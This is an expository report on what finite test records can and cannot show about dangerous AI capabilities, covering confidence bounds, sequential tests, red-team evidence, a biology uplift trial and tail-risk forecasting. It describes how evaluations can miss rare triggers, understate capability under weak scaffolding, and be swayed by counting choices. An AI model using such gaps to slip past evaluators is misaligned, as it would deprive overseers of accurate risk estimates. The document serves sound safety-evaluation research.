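# Certifying safety properties of AI models from finite evaluation evidence

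## Evaluation records and the claims made from them

Developers and outside evaluators run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do things such as find and exploit software flaws, manipulate people, or set up its own computing infrastructure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these evaluations as tests of what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the assessments in developers' safety frameworks check for prespecified capabilities, and the findings inform what the developer does next.

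A single good demonstration can show that a model has a capability. Showing that it lacks one is much harder, and some developers say only that they cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at rates that matter for policy. They treat the claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. An evaluator runs n independent trials, counts k successes at the dangerous act, and tests whether the true success rate p is below a threshold p0. The first difficulty is that the evaluator sees little of the model's behavior.

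### The evaluation chain

A language model computes probabilities for possible outputs and samples one, so the same request can end in a refusal on one run and in working attack code on the next. The model's output distribution is the complete set of these probabilities for every input, and nobody can list it in full. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) points out that with some generative models, an evaluator may only be able to draw samples from the output distribution. With transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the evaluator may also be able to look up the probability of a particular output.

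*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) describes a single test in three steps. The evaluator draws an item I (a question, a prompt, a scenario with tools) from a distribution Q. The model samples an output O from a distribution that depends on I. A judge, which may be a program, a person or another model, turns the item and the output into a response L. In this account, the evaluator sees only L, so any other information in the output is lost. The paper uses "task" to mean Q and the judge together, whereas most evaluators would call the drawn item a task.

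One run of the chain is a trial. In the simplest case L equals 1 if the model carried out the dangerous act and 0 if it did not, and the evaluation record is a string of ones and zeros. The success rate is the average of L over everything random in the chain:

p = E[L], with I drawn from Q, O sampled by the model given I, and L returned by the judge.

(Work on software reliability counts failures where dangerous-capability work counts successes. The arithmetic is the same.)

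Every link affects p. A scorer that misses half of the real successes, regardless of the item, halves p. Harder items lower it, and a better prompt may raise it tenfold. So p describes a model under a stated procedure, not the model alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, calls this procedure an "evaluation protocol" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The protocol specifies which items to include, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score. Wu and colleagues use the term more broadly, to mean a rule for choosing queries, which may depend on earlier results, together with an estimator that turns the transcript into a conclusion.

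Wu and colleagues define a capability as any quantity that depends only on how the model's responses are distributed across a family of tasks. This is broader than the word's ordinary meaning, since it covers tendencies to misbehave as well as skills. Under this definition, a model has or lacks a capability whether or not anyone tests for it. The theory assumes that the evaluator knows the whole task family when designing the protocol. They acknowledge that in practice the family may be only partly specified, which seems to be the normal case for open-ended misuse.

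### A threshold picks out a set of distributions

If the threshold is 1%, a model counts as having the capability when its success rate p is at least 1%. The claim "This model stays below the threshold" is then compatible with an unlimited number of output distributions. It is true of a model that never performs the act, a model that performs it 0.5% of the time on every item, and a model that performs it every time on one item in 200 and never on the rest. The last two models both have a success rate of 0.5%.

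*Generalized Uniformity Testing* (Batu and Canonne, 2017), a paper in the branch of theoretical computer science called distribution testing, defines a property as the subset of all distributions over some domain that have that property. A tester draws samples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 2/3, it must accept if the distribution is in the subset and reject if the distribution is further than a set distance from every member. The tester may give either answer for a distribution just outside the subset, which a fixed number of samples could not reliably separate from its neighbours inside. A success rate of 0.999% is similarly hard to distinguish from one of 1%.

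A hypothesis is set-valued (statisticians say "composite") if it only places the true distribution somewhere in a set. Testing such a hypothesis can require more samples than testing a single distribution. For example, the number of samples needed to check whether they come from the uniform distribution over a known set of m outcomes grows like the square root of m. Batu and Canonne proved that if the set is unknown but has the same size, the number grows like m to the power 2/3. With a million outcomes, ignoring constants, that means 10,000 samples instead of 1,000.

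### Average rate, worst case, and any elicitation

People who assert that a model is below a threshold may mean quite different things by it.

The mildest claim is about the average: over items drawn from Q, the success rate is below p0. Sampling works well for this claim because, as Wu and colleagues note, independent draws from Q are enough, with no assumption about the model's internals. The claim must still state which population the average covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. The uncertainty about the wider universe is larger because it includes the chance involved in which questions ended up in the benchmark, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on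 the population. This is easy to miss when testing for a dangerous capability, because 50 items run ten times each yield as many results as 500 items run once each but cover far less of the population.

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* distinguishes between two inferences from a sample of test results. The first is to the distribution behind the sample, and the second is to the hidden property the test is supposed to measure, such as reasoning ability or safety. Adding trials or items tightens the interval but improves only the first inference. If the items represent real attacks poorly, even a very precise estimate of p does not measure the model's safety against those attacks.

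A worst-case claim is stronger because it requires the success rate to be below p0 on every input. Wu and colleagues write it as the supremum (least upper bound) of the risk over all tasks in the family. Of the two models with an average rate of 0.5%, one has a worst-case rate of 0.5% and the other has a worst-case rate of 100%. If every trial uses a freshly drawn item, a count of successes cannot distinguish the two models.

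Real failures do cluster in this way. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports experiments with templated prompts in which the model's answer was the majority vote of several samples. As the number of votes grew, the remaining failures were concentrated on fewer inputs. With eight votes, nine combinations of model and template produced no failures in 100,000 evaluations, but the paper still says that systematic failures may emerge with a larger budget. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) measure, for each prompt, how many generations it takes to get an unsafe one. They warn that in well-aligned models the unsafe output may never appear under any feasible sampling budget. Wu and colleagues prove that no feasible amount of black-box testing is enough for some worst-case claims.

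Another claim, probably the one most readers of a safety report have in mind, is that nobody could get the model over the threshold by any means available to them. This claim covers all available elicitation procedures as well as all inputs. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, further training and effort. The guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats measuring the upper bound of a capability and measuring typical performance as separate objectives. An evaluator measuring the upper bound may have to change the prompts between runs to reduce refusals.

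*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example of how far a test can understate a model's capability. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several. An upper bound based on the original runs would have been correct for that test procedure but far too low for the model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. They allow that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse by people if they were better than any attacker at drawing out capabilities.

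### Estimating, refuting and certifying

An evaluator can use a record for several purposes, which need different amounts of evidence. Estimating p means giving a value for it and saying how far off that value may be. Wu and colleagues require the estimate to be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the class under study.

Some claims are easier to refute than others. One genuine success refutes "the model never does this", but not "the model does this less than 1% of the time". A single success in 500 trials is still some evidence that the rate is below 1%, because a rate of exactly 1% would produce five successes on average.

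Certifying a model means asserting that it has the safety property, using a procedure with a stated limit on how often it makes that assertion wrongly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) defines this limit exactly for AI agents attempting long tasks. An evaluator is valid at level α if, under every unsafe setting of the success rates, the probability that it ever issues a certificate is at most α. The paper sets no requirement for most safe models, and the evaluator may return "unresolved" for them, so a missing certificate does not show that a model is unsafe.

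The wording of the certified claim also matters a great deal. Suppose a dangerous task has four milestones, and an agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, and under the paper's modelling assumptions, this record supports the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task over 169 attempts, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same forty failures support that claim for only 10 attempts.

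### Five hundred trials and a threshold of 1%

This report uses one example from here on. An evaluator runs 500 independent trials of a model under a fixed procedure, meaning that the result of one trial does not change the chances in any other. The threshold is 1%. The record contains either no successes, which makes it a clean record, or exactly one.

The 1% failure rate is taken as given. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a certification scheme for AI regulation, argues that the acceptable failure rate is a normative decision that an authority must make before any testing, as aviation did when it set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Statistics can help check whether a model meets such a limit, but cannot determine what the limit should be.

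The likelihood of a success rate p is the probability of the observed record if p is the true rate. For a clean record, it is (1 − p)^500, which is 0.66% at p = 1% and 61% at p = 0.1%. For a record with one success, it is 500 × p × (1 − p)^499, which is 3.3% at p = 1% and 30% at p = 0.1%.

The false-certification rate of a rule is the highest probability that the rule certifies a model, over all success rates that count as unsafe. This rate is 0.66% if the evaluator certifies only when the record shows no successes, and about 4% if the evaluator also certifies when it shows one.

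A 95% upper confidence bound is computed from the record by a method that gives a value below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. If the event doesn't occur in n trials, the bound is roughly 3/n, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates for software failures. Here that is about 0.6%.

These quantities describe how a method performs over many possible records. They do not give the probability that the model being evaluated is below the threshold. For example, if an evaluator with a false-certification rate of 4% receives only unsafe models, it will issue few certificates, but all of them will be wrong.

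Assigning a probability to this model's success rate requires a prior, a distribution over the possible success rates before the trials. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to sum to one, giving the posterior, the distribution after the trials. The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the record under one by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

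Comparing two exact rates is simple. A record of 500 trials with no success favours p = 0.1% over p = 1% by a factor of 92, and a record with one success favours it by a factor of 9. But the evaluator's hypothesis is "below 1%", which also includes a rate of 0.9%, and the clean record favours 0.9% over 1% by a factor of only 1.7. "At or above 1%" likewise includes both 1% and 50%. Neither hypothesis gives the record a definite probability until someone assigns a weight to each rate it includes, and the trials do not determine those weights. If nobody can defend a particular set of weights, how confident may an evaluator be that the model's rate is below 1% after 500 trials with no success, or with one?

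## What a run of clean trials shows about a success rate

If the trials are independent and each has the same success rate p, an evaluator can calculate an upper bound on p from the record without a prior. Items may differ in difficulty as long as each trial draws a new one at random, because p is then the average success rate across items. The bound is invalid if trials depend on one another, as they may when many prompts come from one template, or if the scorer misses successes.

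### The exact bound and the rule of three

A model with success rate p gets through n trials without a success with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A model with a rate above the bound had less than a 5% chance of producing the clean record.

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the shortcut p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 500 trials, the exact bound is 0.597% and the rule gives 0.600%. For 20 trials, the exact bound is 13.9% and the rule gives a more cautious 15%.

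If the record contains successes, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 5%. For one success in 500 trials, the equation is

(1 − p)^500 + 500 × p × (1 − p)^499 = 0.05,

and the solution is 0.945%. These are known as Clopper–Pearson bounds.

| Successes in 500 trials | Chance of so few if p = 1% | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66% | 0.60% | 0.92% |
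| 1 | 4.0% | 0.95% | 1.32% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 1.25% | 1.67% |

At 95% confidence, a model with no successes passes the 1% threshold, and a model with one success narrowly passes. At 99% confidence, only the model with no successes passes. The evaluator therefore has to choose the confidence level before the trials, since anyone who has seen one success has a reason to settle for 95%. The result also depends on the type of interval. Statistical software often reports two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end. For one success in 500, the upper end of that interval is 1.11%, so the model fails.

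Certifying a success rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes at least 299 trials, all of them clean. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% has a 5.004% chance of a clean record after 298 trials and a 4.954% chance after 299, which is below the 5% that 95% confidence allows. An evaluator who wants to tolerate one success needs at least 473 trials.

### How often a safe model passes

In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's one-sided test, the evaluator can claim safety only by rejecting the hypothesis that p is at or above the threshold. The p-value is the chance of seeing at most the observed number of successes if p equals the threshold exactly, and the second column of the table above gives this value. Rejecting at the 5% level is the same as finding a 95% upper bound below the threshold.

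The test limits how often unsafe models pass. Its power is the probability that a model that is below the threshold passes, and this depends heavily on how far below it is. If the evaluator runs 299 trials and requires a clean record, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, but a model with a rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. Requiring a clean record over 500 trials lowers these figures to 61% and 8%, because a longer run gives a safe model more chances to produce a success. Allowing one success in 500 raises them to 91% and 29%. To give the 0.5% model about an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs roughly 1,950 trials and must allow up to 12 successes.

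Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves for this purpose and apply their tools to published evaluation data. They report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are statistically underpowered at the thresholds their accompanying policy claims imply. In an extreme case, with 50 trials and a threshold of 1%, the power is zero for every model, because even a clean record leaves an upper bound of 5.8%. Evaluators could then truthfully report that they found no sign of the capability, but they would probably have reported the same about a model with a rate of 1%, which produces 50 clean trials 61% of the time.

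Deciding whether to stop early by looking at results as they arrive can raise the false-certification rate. Suppose an evaluator certifies a model after 299 trials if all are clean, and otherwise continues to 473 trials and allows one success. For a model with a 1% success rate, each rule on its own has a false-certification rate just under 5%, but the combination has a rate of 7.6% because the model gets two chances to pass.

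The sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem. After every trial, the evaluator updates the ratio of the results' probability under a safe rate to their probability under the threshold rate. With 0.1% as the safe rate and 1% as the threshold, each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 1.009 and each success divides it by 10. The evaluator certifies the model if the ratio reaches a set upper limit and stops without certifying it if the ratio falls to a lower limit. With an upper limit of 20, which keeps the false-certification rate at or below 5%, a model passes after 332 clean trials, and a single success raises that number by about 254. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that their sequential procedure matches the guarantees of a fixed-size test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, though some runs will be longer than the fixed test.

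Evaluations usually cover several capabilities, and the chance of issuing at least one wrong certificate grows with the number of capabilities. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so with ten capabilities each test must reach 0.5% instead of 5%. At a threshold of 1%, that requires 528 clean trials per capability, so 500 are no longer enough. Simes's method ranks the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with i × 5% divided by the number of tests. It is less strict when many of the records are clean, but it requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways.

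The evaluator needs the correction when issuing a separate certificate for each capability, but not when issuing a single certificate that requires the model to pass all ten tests. The single certificate is wrong only if the model is at or above the threshold on at least one capability and still passes the test for that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### How far a record moves the odds

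*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a test record should change someone's opinion, which a confidence bound does not provide. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security firm, and she argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Her measure, the evidential ceiling, is the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between elevated risk and acceptable risk, given a testing budget. Elevated risk means a harm rate of exactly p_u, and acceptable risk means a fixed fraction r of that rate, which she usually sets at one half.

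A clean record multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − r × p_u)]^n.

For 500 clean trials, with 1% as the elevated rate and 0.5% as the acceptable one, the multiplier is 0.08, a shift towards safety by a factor of 12. Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the multiplier down to a chosen value τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − r × p_u)], or roughly −ln τ / [p_u × (1 − r)].

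At an elevated rate of 1%, halving the odds takes 138 clean trials, cutting them tenfold takes 458, and cutting them a hundredfold takes 915. At 0.1%, each number is about ten times larger. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean record cannot halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in categories with rates this low and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that the mathematics is new, and traces the underlying bound to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on studies in which nothing went wrong.

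She also compares the weight of a clean record with that of a single observed harm. For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the two are equally strong evidence at an elevated rate of 1.33 in 1,000, which she calls the crossing rate. Above that rate, the clean record is stronger evidence than the harm. At an elevated rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong, measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the factor).

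If the elevated rate is 1%, one harm in 520 prompts also favours the safer hypothesis, because an elevated-risk model would have produced about five. A clean record favours it more strongly. A single harm counts against safety only when the elevated rate is below twice the crossing rate, or 2.7 in 1,000. Kaur states this, but her summary, that a clean sheet outweighs "a single reproduced failure", is easy to misread as weighing evidence for safety against evidence against it.

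Her treatment of red teaming, in which people or programs actively search for ways to make a model misbehave, seems more useful in practice. Developers often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harm. Kaur shows that this rate alone doesn't determine how much evidence of safety a failed attack provides. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at an elevated rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failures in a row shift the odds by less than a factor of 9. If it succeeds against 90% of both unsafe and acceptable models, a failure doesn't shift the odds at all.

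These rates are illustrative, and measuring real ones is hard. The evaluator has to measure how often the procedure brings out the capability in a reference model known to have it, and how often the procedure succeeds against models that are in fact acceptable. The way trials are counted also changes. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

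Kaur then checks eight evaluation suites. She uses only the size of each suite and assumes the harm rates, so the result describes the suites' designs and not the quality of their prompts. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%, where a model would get a clean record on AdvBench 59% of the time. The suites are worse for comparing models. If two models had harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, AdvBench would detect the difference only 23% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. She acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest, for example, measures whether models refuse harmless requests.

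The main limit of the framework is that it compares two exact rates, while the claim "below 1%" covers a range. The factor of 12 for 500 clean trials holds only if a rate of 0.5% represents a safe model, and the trials provide no basis for that choice. The figure of 299 prompts doesn't depend on it, because the one-sided test limits the chance of wrongly certifying a model at any rate of 1% or higher.

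### A trial that found no significant difference

A failure to find danger is especially easy to mistake for a finding of safety when an evaluation compares two groups of people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Roughly half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

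Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models that cut the success rate by three quarters and with models that more than doubled it, so they don't show that the models gave no help.

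The trial was too small for the success rates observed, and Hong and colleagues call it underpowered. They had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

A later, unplanned analysis pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimated the uplift for a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models helped at least somewhat. Participants with models also did better at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. These results don't prove uplift, but they suggest that the models made some difference.

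The significance test failed to reject the hypothesis that the models provide no help. To certify low uplift, the evaluator has to reject the opposite hypothesis, that the uplift is at least as large as some harmful level. The result depends on which level is chosen. If one accepts the statistical model, the pooled estimate supports the claim that the uplift is less than threefold, but not that it is less than twofold. Hong and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices, and they warn against using the results to estimate worst-case risk. The models in the trial are also now more than a year old.

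### Rates too low to show by testing

A 1% threshold is lenient for a catastrophic act by a system that people use millions of times a day. Engineers faced much lower thresholds in the early 1990s, when aircraft and nuclear plants began to depend on complex software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

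Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could do better by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a curve to data from an earlier experiment, in which six stages of repair had reduced one program's failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input. If the curve held all the way to the target, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The gains shrink because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

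Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. In their model, an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and watches a program run for a time t0 without failure. The probability that the program runs for a further time t without failure is then t0 / (t0 + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an even chance of a further billion hours requires a billion hours already observed without failure.

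The same reasoning applies to trials. If every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability that n clean trials are followed by m more is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 500 clean trials, the chance of another 500 is about 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.05%. Other priors give other numbers, but after a short test, support for a claim about a long deployment still has to come mostly from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The engineer essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

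Strong priors need their own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good track record supplies enough. If a development method has produced n systems and all of them met their targets, someone who started out ignorant of the method's success rate should give the next system a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) of meeting its target, which is 83% after four systems. Even this figure assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

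These arguments set no fixed limit on how low a failure rate testing can support. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object that other writers had credited them with hard limits, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. They had meant only that each claim, at each level of confidence, requires a certain amount of failure-free operation. Long tests have become less expensive because engineers can simulate them on cheap computers. But they add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs are trustworthy. Language models are much easier to test in bulk than flight computers, and a million clean trials would lower the bound to about 3 in a million. At that level, a judge that overlooks a particular kind of success could matter far more than the sample size.

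### Extrapolating from the tail

Some recent work tries to estimate rates that are too low to observe directly by collecting more from each trial than pass or fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled response to the query shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses on the first attempt may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. The evaluator can measure this probability by sampling repeatedly or, for a specific output, compute it from the model's token probabilities.

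Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst queries in a larger sample will be. They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For each score, they take the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for one broad class of distributions, these logarithms plotted against the scores approach a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the points for the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

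Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are dangerous for a safety evaluator because they understate the risk, and a third is a lot for forecasts that come without a margin of error. They list uncertainty estimates among future improvements.

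The method depends on assumptions that evaluators cannot fully check with the test set. The tail must have the limiting shape that gives a straight line, which is one of three possible shapes. The ten highest scores must already lie in that tail. Queries in deployment must come from the same distribution as the test queries, but real attackers adapt their queries to the model's responses. Suppose that one query in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply, while all the others are harmless. A sample of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the sampled scores contain no sign of the phrase, so the fitted line will be smooth even though its prediction is wrong.

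The method also needs elicitation probabilities above zero, so an evaluator who has only 500 trials without a failure cannot fit a line. When Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling outputs, they drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries. That is a much larger experiment than one might expect from forecasts based on small query sets.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare harmful output for a single query. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful outputs more often. They sample from this version and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary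 samples at that rate would contain no harmful output 95% of the time. If the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Other researchers search for inputs that trigger rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a method that makes ten open-weight and two frontier models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, then estimates how often this would happen under a reference distribution of prompts. The estimate is only as relevant as that distribution. The search alone does not give a rate because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". A search can find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it. It can also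 miss failures by covering the wrong inputs, so an evaluator who infers a low rate from a search that found nothing needs some reason to think it would have found failures if they existed.

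## Which properties a finite number of tests can establish

A single observed instance refutes the claim that a model never performs a dangerous act, but no statistical method can prove that claim from clean trials. Suppose a rule for certifying the claim after n trials certifies a harmless model with probability β. A model that performs the act with small probability p on each trial produces the same clean record with probability (1 − p)^n, so the rule certifies it with probability at least β × (1 − p)^n, which approaches β as p approaches zero. If the false-certification rate may not exceed 5%, then β cannot exceed 5% either, so the rule is no more likely to certify a harmless model than one that ignores the trials and certifies 5% of models at random.

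The claim "below 1%" avoids this problem for a model with a rate of 0.1%, because every unsafe rate is at least 0.9 percentage points higher.

### Claims with a margin

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, generalise this argument to any claim about a distribution. They call a hypothesis verifiable if, for every error limit α above zero, some method asserts it with probability at most α when it is false, however many trials are run, and with probability approaching 1 as trials accumulate when it is true. A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable.

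Genin and Kelly's "The Topology of Statistical Verifiability" proves that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when its set of distributions is open in the weak topology. A set is open if each distribution in it has some margin within which every distribution also belongs to the set. In the weak topology, two distributions are within a margin of each other if they give nearly the same probabilities to some finite list of events the evaluator can check. The theorem assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution and mild technical conditions, which counts of successes and failures satisfy.

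A verifiable set must be open, by the same reasoning as above. If unsafe distributions lie arbitrarily close to a safe one, then for any fixed number of trials, a method will certify the safe distribution and some unsafe one with nearly the same probability. If it certifies the safe distribution with probability above α, it will also certify some unsafe one with probability above α.

For the other direction, Genin and Kelly construct a method. Applied to a success rate, it certifies "below p0" when the observed rate is lower than p0 by at least

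√( ln(π²n² / 6α) / 2n ).

This margin shrinks to zero as n grows, so any model strictly below the threshold eventually passes. The chances of a false certificate sum to at most α over all n, so the evaluator may check after every trial. However, at a threshold of 1% and an α of 5%, the method needs about 136,000 clean trials, while the exact bound for a fixed number of trials needs 299. Genin and Kelly use the method only to prove that verification is possible.

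Under the theorem, "below 1%" and "at or below 1%" are different kinds of claim. The rates below 1% form an open set, since even 0.999% is a small distance from the limit. The rates at or below 1% do not, because they include 1% itself, and some rates above 1% are arbitrarily close to it. So an evaluator can refute "at or below 1%" but cannot verify it.

The difference between "at most" and "below" rarely matters in practice. If a regulation requires a rate of at most 1%, an evaluator can certify the stricter claim "below 1%", which excludes only compliant models whose rate is exactly 1%. But a requirement that something never happen means a rate of at most zero, and there is no stricter claim to certify because no rate is below zero.

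The same distinction applies to some of the assumptions behind a test. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), which builds on the theorem, gives conditional dependence as an example of a verifiable hypothesis, so conditional independence can only be refuted. For example, an evaluator can establish that success depends on which template a prompt came from, but never that success is completely independent of the template.

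### Quantities with a bound on one side

For some quantities, data can supply a lower bound but never an upper one. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) gives examples, including the number of peaks in the curve that describes how a continuous quantity is distributed. A statistician can conclude with 95% confidence that the curve has at least three peaks, but cannot in general set an upper limit. A thousand tiny bumps would add a thousand peaks while changing every probability so little that no realistic sample would reveal them, but flattening a large peak changes the probabilities noticeably. A very small change in the distribution can therefore greatly increase the number of peaks but cannot reduce it, a property Donoho calls semicontinuity.

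His procedure starts from a set of distributions that contains the true one with 95% probability. With 500 measurements of a single quantity, this set could be every distribution whose cumulative probabilities all lie within about 6 percentage points of the observed ones. The statistician then finds the distribution in the set with the fewest peaks. If the true distribution is in the set, it has at least that many peaks.

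The same argument applies to the failure modes of an AI system, although these are distinct ways of going wrong rather than peaks in a curve. An evaluator who has seen four kinds of attack succeed can say that the model has at least four failure modes, but cannot certify that it has at most four, because a fifth might occur only once in a billion trials.

Tests can set an upper limit on the number of failure modes if rare ones are excluded. Suppose each trial shows at most one failure mode, and the evaluator counts only those that occur in at least 1% of trials. There can be at most 100 of these, and 757 trials have at least a 95% chance of revealing them all. The evaluator can then say how many common failure modes the model has, but a rare one may be just as useful to an attacker.

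Devroye and Lugosi (2002) show that a statistician can decide whether a density has a single peak, which appears to contradict Donoho. They explain that the literature defines testability in several ways, and that a property can be testable under one definition but not another. Their definition requires only that the method make finitely many mistakes as the data accumulate, with no limit on the chance of error at any particular sample size.

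Under a similar standard, which Genin and Kelly call limiting verifiability, even "never" is verifiable. The evaluator starts by announcing that the model never performs the act, and withdraws that claim the first time the model does. If the claim is true, the evaluator is right from the start, and if it is false, the model will eventually perform the act in a trial. But the evaluator cannot know whether a withdrawal is still to come, so the method gives no error rate to someone who must decide on a release after 500 trials.

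### Expected harm

A success rate counts all successes equally, though one dangerous output may cause far more damage than another. A regulator may therefore prefer a limit on expected harm, the average damage per output.

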